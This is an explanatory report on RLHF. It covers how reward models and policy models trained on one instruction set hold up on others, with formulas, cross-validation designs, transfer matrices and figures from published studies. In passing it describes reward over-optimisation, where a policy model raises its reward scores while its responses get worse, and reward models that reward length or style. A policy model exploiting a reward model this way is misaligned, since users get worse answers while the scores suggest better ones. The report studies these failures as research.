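# Do reward models and policy models in RLHF keep their quality on other instruction sets?

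## The three instruction sets and the two models of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. RLHF trains it further in three stages, each with its own set of instructions, or prompts, which are the texts the model must respond to. This produces two models. The policy model writes responses, and the reward model gives each response a single score, from which the policy model learns. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of RLHF, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models.

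Because the stages have separate instructions, developers train each model on one set and use it on another. The policy model learns from good answers to the first set of instructions and later writes responses to a different set. The reward model learns from comparisons on a second set and later scores responses to a third. Whether the models keep their quality on the new instructions depends on what differs between the sets and has to be tested empirically.

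### The three stages

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions with good answers and train the pretrained model to reproduce the answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 instructions, some from their contractors and some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API), and paid the contractors to write the answers. The fine-tuned model is the first policy model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.

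The second stage, reward modelling, used about 33,000 instructions. Here the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each instruction instead of writing one, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per instruction, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model learns from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of paired comparisons. For an instruction $x$, it puts the probability that people prefer response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at

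$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to instruction $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

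Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D_{\text{pref}}$ for the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that set. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and if the two responses tie, the loss is 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Adding 10 to every score, or to the scores of all responses to one instruction, would not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores before the next stage so that the contractors' written answers had an average score of zero. A single shift cannot make scores comparable across instructions, and the pairs contain no information about how scores for different instructions compare.

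Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs instructions alone. InstructGPT's set had about 31,000, all from the API, with no human labels. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs a loop in which the policy model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Leaving aside a further term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve performance on standard language benchmarks, PPO maximises

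$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

$D_{\text{RL}}$ is the third set of instructions, $\pi_\phi$ is the current policy model with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is its probability of writing $y$ in response to $x$. The reward model $r_\theta$ stays fixed. The second term is the KL penalty. Its logarithm is positive when the current policy model is more likely to write a response than the starting model was. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used $\beta = 0.05$ in its PPO runs, so a response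 that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty is meant to limit reward over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

The third set supplies only the instructions $x$ in this objective. The two models supply everything else, so any error $r_\theta$ makes on these instructions directly affects training, with no human label to correct it.

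### How each model gets its score

A test of a reward model needs preference pairs that it did not see in training. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, which LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, write in a form equivalent to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big],$$

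where $N$ is the number of test pairs and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Random scores reach 50%. Chance depends on the format, though: most of the RewardBench 2 benchmark sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so random scores get 25% there, and 60% on that test is a much better result than 60% on pairs.

The top of the scale is less clear than the bottom because people disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If each contractor independently gave the "right" label with the same probability, that probability would be about 84%, and even a perfect reward model could not be expected to score higher on single labels of this kind. This rough calculation suggests that an accuracy in the seventies on human labels can be respectable. Accuracy also ignores the size of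 the gap between the two scores. A preferred response that scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one that scores 5 higher, although the two gaps affect the PPO objective very differently.

The policy model has no labels to match, so its score comes from a judge. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate responses from 1 to 7. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10, asking it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The alternative is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed baseline. A win rate depends on both the baseline and the judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) reports that a PPO-trained model won 46.8% of comparisons with a simulated judge and 55.1% with human judges, while the supervised model it started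 from won 36.7% and 44.3%. Both kinds of judge ranked the PPO-trained model higher, but the win rates from human judges were about eight points higher for each model.

A developer can test a policy model on a new instruction set with the instructions and a judge, but testing a reward model requires labelled pairs on those instructions, which a reinforcement learning set normally lacks.

### Instructions, responses and labels

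A preference dataset consists of instructions, responses, and the standard used to label the responses. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define the first two changes. In prompt shift, the test instructions follow a different distribution from the training instructions. In response shift, the instructions follow the same distribution but the responses come from a different source, such as another model or a later version of the same one. To isolate prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, all labelled by the same people. To isolate response shift, they kept the instructions of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and had two Llama 3 models write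 new responses, which GPT-4 then labelled under the original protocol. LeVine and colleagues separated the two changes by taking English texts with English summaries and translating only the texts, only the summaries, or both.

Prompt shift changes the instructions, and therefore the text of the responses, but the method of producing them stays the same.

The third change, which can be called labelling shift, is a change in the standard for judging responses, while the text of the data stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A response that complies with a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in training but rejected in evaluation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) deliberately uses two standards. Human annotators produce "gold"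 labels under a strict protocol, language models produce cheaper "silver" labels, and the developers test a reward model trained on the silver labels against the gold ones.

Changing the labellers but not their instructions seems to matter less, at least within one pool of contractors. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups in training. Still, if two datasets had different labellers, a drop of that size between them could easily be mistaken for an effect of new instructions.

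### One programming question, stage by stage

An example from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers, illustrates the changes. Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order of the items. In a real experiment, this question would belong to only one of the three sets, but it could be any of them.

The supervised fine-tuning set pairs the question with a good answer from a user, such as a one-line solution with `dict.fromkeys`, and the policy model learns to reproduce that answer. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to this method, notes that this step uses the same training objective as pretraining, but on new text.

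In the preference set, the question has two answers. The one-liner has 41 votes, and the other answer, with 3 votes, converts the list to a `set`, which removes the duplicates but can change the order. The votes determine which answer is labeled as preferred. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset of this kind, pairs higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones and includes at most ten pairs per question.

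In the reinforcement learning set, the question comes without an answer. The policy model might write a tidy loop with a helpful explanation, but the loop adds each item to a list of items already seen before checking whether the item is on that list, so the code returns nothing. The reward model must score this response. It was trained on answers that people wrote, and its training data may not include any polished answers that fail in this way.

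| Stage | Instruction | Responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | User's question | One human-written answer | None; the answer serves as the model to copy |
| Reward modelling | User's question | Two human-written answers | Votes of site users |
| Reinforcement learning | User's question | Policy model's answer, changing as training goes on | None; the reward model's score stands in |
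| Final test | User's question | Trained policy model's answer | GPT-4 or a human judge |

So the kind of instruction hardly changes from row to row. The responses change a lot between the second and third rows, and the standard of judgement changes again in the last row, from votes to a judge's rating. A pipeline can reduce the shift in responses. InstructGPT's preference data mostly compared responses from the supervised policy models, with some from PPO-trained ones, so its reward model had at least learned from the kind of text it would score.

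### Three meanings of "in-domain"

Tests on new instructions come at different distances from the training data, and one word often covers several of them.

The instruction set nearest to the training data is a held-out split, which contains instructions from the same source and the same stage that were set aside before training. One instruction yields many pairs, so dividing the pairs at random would put the same instruction on both sides. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so that no user with prompts in the training set also appeared in the test set, and they removed prompts that shared a long opening. Lin and colleagues use "in-distribution", the usual near-synonym of "in-domain", in this narrow sense. For their reward models trained on UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback's own validation split is in-distribution and five other datasets are out-of-distribution.

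A cross-split test goes one step further by using held-out instructions from another stage of the same pipeline. Lu and colleagues split Stack Exchange into segments for supervised fine-tuning, preference data and reinforcement learning, and tested each model on the other stages' segments. They called all of these datasets "in-domain", which is fair in that they share a source. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, similarly splits Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, into 10,000 instructions for fine-tuning, 10,000 for preferences, 20,000 unlabelled ones for algorithms such as PPO, and 2,000 for validation. When the split is random, the segments differ only by chance, so a cross-split test involves almost no prompt shift. Other pipelines are less uniform, such as InstructGPT's, where the first two sets mixed customers' prompts with prompts written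 by contractors but the reinforcement learning set contained only customers' prompts.

A cross-domain test uses instructions from a different source, task or subject. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* trains on the AlpacaFarm segments and tests on 805 instructions from five other collections. The evaluation set is also called AlpacaFarm, so a reader who sees only the name could mistake this for a cross-split test.

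Ouyang and colleagues use a similarly broad label, "on the API distribution" rather than "in-domain", for results on two groups of prompts. Customers sent one group to InstructGPT models and the other to the older GPT-3. The InstructGPT prompts resemble the training data, while the GPT-3 prompts, by the paper's own account, are mostly not in the style of instructions. Although both groups came through the same API, they are different populations, so good results on the GPT-3 prompts are evidence of stronger generalization than the shared label implies.

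### Why developers want the carry-over

The question matters in practice because labels are expensive. Written answers cost the most. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls collecting them from users at scale prohibitively expensive and notes that people are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one. Choosing is cheaper, but *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) still describes the cost of large-scale human preference data as the bottleneck in training good reward models. Labels also become outdated, because the model changes with every update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need to collect preferences on responses from the model being trained as a difficulty, along with cost and operational complexity. Collecting human ratings during reinforcement learning would solve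 this, but Hugging Face's guide rules that out as too expensive and too slow.

Instructions without labels are plentiful by comparison, because users write them all day. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that learns partly from unlabelled data, argues that earlier work on reward models overlooked this supply. For some tasks, developers can now do without preference labels. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with the known result or runs generated code against tests. This method needs a reference answer or a test suite, which are not available for requests such as writing a cover letter or giving advice on a difficult colleague.

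For requests of that kind, one can limit human labelling by training a reward model on some labelled instructions, then running reinforcement learning on a much larger unlabelled set. Adding another 100,000 instructions to the preference set would require people to rank several hundred thousand more responses. Adding them to the reinforcement learning set would require only computing time, provided that the reward model still ranks the better response first on instructions it has never seen.

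## Testing a model on the other stages' instructions

To find out whether a model keeps its quality on new instructions, developers hold part of the data out of training and test on it. What the result means depends on which part they hold out. The four usual procedures are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the term "cross-validation" loosely.

| Procedure | What the developer holds out | What a good score supports |
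|---|---|---|
| k-fold cross-validation | A random share of the instructions, in rotation | The same training recipe will work on more instructions from this pool |
| Grouped k-fold | Everything from some labellers, users or authors, in rotation | The recipe will work for new labellers, users or authors of the same kind |
| Cross-split test | Instructions from another stage of the pipeline | This model can work on that stage's instructions, with responses like those in the test |
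| Leaving one domain out | A whole source, task or subject, in rotation | The recipe will work on a new domain that resembles the ones in the collection |

### Random folds and grouped folds

In k-fold cross-validation, a developer randomly divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. The developer repeats this with a new model until each fold has been the test set once. With 10,000 instructions and k = 5, the developer trains five models, each on 8,000 instructions, and tests each on the other 2,000. The average of the five scores is an estimate for the training method, because each model is tested on only one fold.

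Random folds give misleading results when the data come in clusters. For example, the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking of up to nine responses share many of the same responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one training set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same response could appear in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. Scattering such pairs across random folds would test the model on responses it had already learned to rank. Grouped k-fold prevents this by keeping each group in a single fold.

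InstructGPT's labeller test, for example, used five groups of labellers as the folds. Over three random seeds, the reward models' accuracy fell from 72.4 ± 0.4% on the groups in training to 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out. The lower figure is also only about three points below the rate at which the training labellers agreed with each other. If the 72.4% includes comparisons that the models had trained on, part of the gap is ordinary overfitting, and the drop due to new labellers is less than the full 2.8 points.

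The result applies to a fairly narrow population. OpenAI's team had about 40 contractors, so the groups averaged at most about eight people. All the contractors had passed the same screening test, worked from the same labeling instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The experiment also held out people rather than prompts, so it provides no evidence about new instructions.

A study can hold out groups without rotating them. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which describes a reward model for personalised writing, uses a single split in which no author appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The training set has about 17,200 preference samples but only 63 authors, and the number of authors is the relevant sample size for a claim about new authors. A separate test set covers genres that the model did not train on, which separates the effect of a new author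 from that of a new genre.

### Another stage or another domain

A cross-split test needs only one trained model and doesn't require rotating the splits between stages. A good score is weak evidence that the model keeps its quality on other instruction sets if the stages' instructions come from a random split of one dataset. It is better evidence if the stages used prompts from different people, as InstructGPT's did.

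Leaving one domain out is a harder test of the training recipe. With Stack Exchange data, a developer could train on the programming, mathematics and physics sites, test on the cooking site, and then repeat with each of the other sites held out. Four sites give only four scores, however many thousand pairs each site has, which is a weak basis for predicting the score on a fifth. In a stricter version, the developer trains on one domain and tests on each of the others, as Le, Cao and colleagues did with preference datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). They use held-out data from the same source to check whether the model learned that source's preferences, and data from other sources to check whether what it learned is still useful when the prompts, response style or dataset quirks change.

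### The plateau that prompted the check

Lu and colleagues began running cross-split tests in 2024 because of a puzzling result. They built both policy and reward models from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and varied the amount of training data to get models of different quality. They trained nine policy models on 50 to 10,000 Stack Exchange examples each and used the pretrained model without fine-tuning as the tenth. They also trained nine reward models on 50 to 100,000 preference pairs each, and the tenth had an untrained output layer. They then ran PPO on every pairing of a policy model with a reward model, with the same questions each time.

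Better reward and policy models generally gave a better RLHF result, which GPT-4 judged by rating answers to Stack Exchange questions. Above a certain quality, though, improving either model further didn't help. The paper places this plateau among the five best models of each kind. If the reward models' ranking followed the amount of training data as intended, the five best had between 5,000 and 100,000 training pairs. Up to twenty times as much preference data would then have raised the reward model's accuracy without improving the final policy.

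The PPO runs lasted only 200 steps with 32 questions each, or 6,400 responses in all. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. A longer run, or one that trained all the weights, might have made more use of the better reward models, so the plateau may partly reflect the limited training.

### The sanity check

The plateau could have occurred because the models did poorly on instructions from other stages. A policy model that answered the fine-tuning questions well but the reinforcement learning questions badly would start PPO weaker than its score on the fine-tuning questions indicated. A reward model that did poorly on the reinforcement learning questions would give PPO unreliable scores, even if it was accurate on the preference set. Lu and colleagues therefore tested both models on the other stages' data, which they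 called a sanity check.

They divided each of their three Stack Exchange segments into training, development and test splits. These had 100,000, 20,000 and 20,000 examples for reward models, and 20,000, 2,000 and 2,000 for policy models. A reward model could be tested on the reinforcement learning segment because each question came with a high-quality answer and a lower-quality candidate.

Lu and colleagues trained five policy models on the fine-tuning segment and had GPT-4 rate their answers to test questions from the different segments. They also trained five reward models on the preference segment and measured how often these scored the better answer higher, again on test questions from the different segments. The experiment used three random seeds. Both kinds of model performed about equally well across the segments. The policy model kept 96% of its fine-tuning score on the reinforcement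 learning instructions. They concluded that neither kind of model had a significant generalisation problem in this setting. They looked for the cause elsewhere and found that their best reward model disagreed with human judges on 35–40% of pairs of policy-written answers.

That conclusion is reasonable for their pipeline, but the check was easy to pass. All three segments come from Stack Exchange, so a policy model would pass whether it had learned to answer technical questions in general or had only learned patterns specific to Stack Exchange. The check could have exposed accidental differences between segments, such as more recent questions or a different mix of topics in one of them. It could not show how either model would handle requests from another source.

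The reward models also had an easier task than in PPO, where they score whatever the policy model writes. The better and worse answers in the test came with the dataset, like the answers in the training pairs. The check therefore involved almost no prompt shift and, for the reward models, no response shift.

Lu and colleagues call this procedure cross-validation, but they did not rotate the segments between training and testing. They trained no reward model on the reinforcement learning segment and no policy model on the preference segment. This was a cross-split test, and it lacks the score of a model trained on the tested segment, which would have been a useful reference point.

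### What "96% of its score" means

A ratio of two scores depends on where the scale starts. Lu and colleagues report 5.24 and 66.1 for their 7B models in a table on model size. The column headings appear to be swapped, since a rating on a ten-point scale cannot be 66.1. So 5.24 must be the policy model's rating and 66.1 the reward model's accuracy in per cent. If the policy model scored 5.24 on the fine-tuning questions, keeping 96% of that would put it at 5.03, a loss of about a fifth of a point.

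The lowest possible rating is 1, so the policy model would keep 4.03 of its 4.24 points above that, or 95%, which is hardly different from 96%. A stricter baseline would be the rating of the pretrained model before fine-tuning. If that rating were 3, for example, the policy model would keep 2.03 points of a 2.24-point improvement, or 91%.

For a reward model, the choice of floor matters much more, because random scores already reach 50% on pairs. At an accuracy of 66%, keeping 96% means falling to 63.4%. The margin over chance shrinks from 16 points to 13.4, so the reward model keeps only 84% of what it had learned to do better than guessing. In general, if a model with score $s$ keeps a share $\rho$ of it and chance is $c$, the share of the margin that it keeps is

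$$\frac{\rho s - c}{s - c}.$$

With $\rho = 0.96$ and $c = 50\%$, a reward model that starts at 92% accuracy keeps 91% of its margin over chance, but one that starts at 55% keeps 56%. InstructGPT's labeller test happens to give the same ratio as Lu and colleagues' policy model (69.6/72.4 = 0.96), which corresponds to keeping 87.5% of the margin over chance. Accuracies are therefore easier to compare as differences in points, with the chance level stated.

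### The transfer matrix

Differences in percentage points can mislead too, because test sets vary in difficulty. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, reports that a reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7% of test pairs when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only on 54.7% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. A test set with more close pairs will lower every model's accuracy, including that of a model trained on data from the same source.

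A transfer matrix makes this visible. It has training sets as rows and test sets as columns, and the diagonal holds each model's score on held-out data from its own source. Here is an invented example with two sources:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 66% |
| B | 68% | 67% |

Model A scores 4 points lower on B than on A. But a model trained on B gets only 67% there, so model A is just 1 point short of what training on B would have achieved. The other 3 points reflect the difficulty of test set B. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the 4-point difference the source drop and the 1-point difference the target drop. In this report they are the drop and the shortfall. If $a_{ij}$ is the score of a model trained on $i$ and tested on $j$, then

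$$\underbrace{a_{ii} - a_{ij}}_{\text{drop}} = \underbrace{a_{jj} - a_{ij}}_{\text{shortfall}} + \underbrace{(a_{ii} - a_{jj})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

In the other direction, model B gains a point when it moves from B to A, so its drop is −1. But its shortfall is 2 points, because model A gets 70% on A. Someone who looked only at model B's two scores would miss this shortfall. Over the whole matrix, the average drop and the average shortfall are both 1.5 points. The two averages are equal in any complete matrix, because each is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. The measures can differ only for a particular move from one source to another, which is usually what a developer wants to know about.

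Calderon and colleagues compared the two measures in more than 14,000 domain shifts, on seven language tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarisation. They found that a large drop often came from a harder test domain rather than poor transfer. None of the tasks was reward modelling, but the same calculations apply to it. They also gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data, so the shortfall is a fair comparison. If one source has ten times as many training pairs as another, the shortfall partly reflects the difference in dataset size.

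Measuring the shortfall is less practical because it requires labelled training data from the target, and a developer who had those labels could train on them instead. People usually report the drop because it requires only a labelled test set. Lu and colleagues' sanity check, for instance, gives one row of a matrix for each kind of model, which is enough to calculate a drop but not a shortfall.

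Meta tested both its helpfulness reward model and its safety reward model on its helpfulness and safety tests. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on the helpfulness test and 62.8% on the safety test. The safety model scored 64.5% on the safety test and 56.2% on the helpfulness test. The helpfulness model thus trailed the safety model by 1.7 points on safety, while the safety model trailed by 7 points on helpfulness. Because the training mixtures overlapped, this difference is not evidence that helpfulness training transfers better. The helpfulness model had also trained on a good deal of safety data, whereas helpfulness data made up only about a tenth of the safety model's mixture.

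### How small a difference a test can detect

A one-point shortfall is hard to tell from noise. With $n$ independent test pairs and a true accuracy $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 2.1 points for 66% on 2,000 pairs. If models A and B had each taken a different test of 2,000 pairs from source B, the margin on the difference between them would be 2.9 points, nearly three times the shortfall in the example.

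Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison much more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose both models are right on 62% of the pairs and both are wrong on 29%. Model A alone is right on 4% and model B alone on 5%, for totals of 66% and 67%. The models then disagree on only 180 pairs, and the margin on the difference falls to 1.3 points, which is still too wide to establish a one-point shortfall. That would take about 3,500 shared pairs, or about 17,000 pairs for each model with separate test sets.

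This does not help with the drop, because its two scores must come from different test sets. In the example, the drop's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the 4-point drop can be distinguished from noise, but the 1-point shortfall cannot. A developer could therefore have solid evidence of a drop without solid evidence that training on A had lowered the score.

These margins assume that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same instruction are not. If the 2,000 pairs came from 200 instructions with ten pairs each, and the model tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the margin on a single cell could be as large as 6.6 points. Counting instructions instead of pairs, or resampling whole instructions to estimate the error, avoids understating the margin. Training also adds noise, because two runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models, and a larger test set does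 not reduce that noise.

### Matrices for preference datasets

Two papers from 2026 contain full matrices for reward models. Le and colleagues mainly studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, but for reference they also trained strong models on the original labels. The table gives the accuracies of their Llama 3.1 8B reference models on three helpfulness datasets. People labelled Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

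| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 falls by 18.4 points on Anthropic Helpful, while the model trained on Anthropic Helpful falls by only 4.9 points on HelpSteer3. This asymmetry arises entirely because Anthropic Helpful is the harder test. The two models fall short of the model trained on the test set's own data by almost the same amount, 11.7 and 11.6 points. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, even though the HelpSteer3 test set has only 915 pairs and a margin of error of about 3 points. Le and colleagues also report standard deviations over three seeds, all below one point, but the values 0.72 and 0.77 recur so often that they are hard to trust.

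The three harmlessness datasets behave differently. A model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 72.5% on its own test set and 92.6% on that of PKU-SafeRLHF. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored lowest of the three there, at 89.3%, while a model trained on RAIL, which has less than a third as many training pairs, scored 96.5%. The ordering was the same with Qwen3 8B, the other base model in the study. So training on the target source does not always produce the best model for it. The training labels may be noisier than the test labels, but the matrix alone is not enough to tell.

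In Le and colleagues' study, the shortfall averaged 5.2 points across both model families and both categories. The individual cells average 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, where the odd PKU-SafeRLHF results lower the average.

New instructions can account for only part of these shortfalls. Le and colleagues note that their datasets also differ in responses and labelling. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several annotators, while Anthropic's labels are simple choices between two responses. Because prompts, responses, and labelling all change when a model moves between these datasets, the matrix cannot separate their effects.

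*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes a way to make a reward model's scores meaningful partway through a response. An appendix gives a matrix for ordinary reward models as a baseline. The datasets are UltraFeedback, a preference set from Skywork, and HH, which combines Anthropic's helpful and harmless data.

| Trained on | HH | Skywork | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 72.2% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
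| Skywork | 61.9% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The HH model, in the first row, scores between 71% and 74% on all three test sets. On Skywork's test set, however, it falls 18.6 points short of the 92.6% that a model trained on Skywork gets, the largest shortfall in the table. In the invented example, by contrast, a visible drop concealed a small shortfall. The Skywork model loses 30.7 points when it moves to HH, but only 10.3 of those are shortfall. Flat scores across test sets, like those in Lu and colleagues' sanity check, are therefore weaker evidence of good transfer than they seem unless the reader also knows how well a model trained on each test source would score. In their case, a hidden shortfall is unlikely because the segments share a common source.

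A single column of such a matrix can be more informative than a full matrix if the experiment is well controlled. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP (a set of human preferences) and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Each model used 10,000 training pairs to learn only a linear output layer on the same frozen Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the amount of data nor the base model could explain the differences in accuracy. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labelled all the test pairs, so accuracy here measures agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2. Even the model trained on UltraFeedback faced a labelling shift, because its training labels came from a different source.

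## Reward model accuracy on new instructions

The matrices for preference datasets mix the effects of new instructions and new responses. LeVine and colleagues separated these effects by translating only the instructions or only the responses. They tested OpenAssistant's reward model, which uses DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. Its training data included English posts, which serve as the instructions here, and human-ranked summaries of them, which serve as the responses. They used software to translate the test data into French, Spanish and German, and the table gives averages over the three languages.

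| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the posts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. The model therefore kept about 91% of its margin over chance on translated posts but only 70% on translated summaries. Accuracy was similar across the three languages, at 70.2% to 70.4% for translated posts and 65.2% to 66.4% for translated summaries.

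The last column concerns the reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the response it scores higher. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of pairs with similar confidence. It rose with translated summaries. LeVine and colleagues attribute such errors to overconfidence, because accuracy falls faster than confidence when the responses become somewhat unfamiliar. That is bad for PPO, because a mistake by the reward model moves the policy model further when the reward model's confidence is high.

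This evidence comes from one small model on one task. Every request is for a summary, so the experiment cannot show how well a reward model trained on summaries would judge code. Translation is also an imperfect way to shift the responses. If the translation software smooths out the clumsy phrasing that made one summary worse, the original human label may no longer be right. This problem arises only when the summaries are translated, so it could exaggerate the difference between the two shifts.

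LeVine and colleagues also looked for a warning signal that needs no labels. They combined the two scores for a pair into one number, expecting pairs that resemble the training data to score higher. Translated examples looked less familiar than untranslated ones 63% of the time when only the post was translated and 73% when only the summaries were, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a signal would miss many unfamiliar instructions. The training loss also does not constrain the overall level of scores for an instruction, so it does not guarantee that familiar pairs will score higher.

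### When the instruction barely matters

In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the posts until the posts were entirely random. Even then, accuracy fell less than they had expected. They concluded that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts.

Nobody can judge how well a summary covers a post made of random words, so any accuracy above chance on these posts must come from the summaries alone, for instance from their fluency or length. That accuracy therefore doesn't show that the reward model is robust. The drop with translated posts may be small for the same reason, since a reward model that hardly uses the post would be little affected by a post in French.

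A reward model can have the same accuracy across a transfer matrix without having learned how responses relate to instructions. Suppose it simply gives the longer response a higher score, and people prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs in every domain. Its row in the matrix is then 65% throughout, but it would fail when users asked for short answers. Lu and colleagues' reward models did about equally well on all three Stack Exchange segments, but if voters on the site favour a certain style of answer, the models could have done so just by rewarding that style.

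In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary training lets a reward model ignore the instruction. The loss falls whenever the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response grows. Most response pairs appear with only one instruction in the data, so the model can widen the gap without using the instruction.

One experiment tested how much the scores of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, depend on the instruction. It used two datasets from the model's training, kept each pair of responses, and replaced the instruction with random ones from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred around their original values. Some of this is reasonable, because an incoherent response is bad whatever the instruction. But if unrelated instructions barely change the gaps on average, the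 gaps cannot depend much on the correct instruction.

Mao and colleagues then split the score into two parts, $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$. The prompt-free reward $r_2$ depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward $r_1$ depends on both. Training uses only score gaps, so they split the gap $\Delta r$ between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the same way. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

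$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average is over the instructions that could have led to this pair of responses, weighted by how likely each instruction is. Once the prompt-free gap is subtracted, the model should have no preference between the two responses until it gets a particular instruction. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search can find the value of $\Delta r_2$ without training another model.

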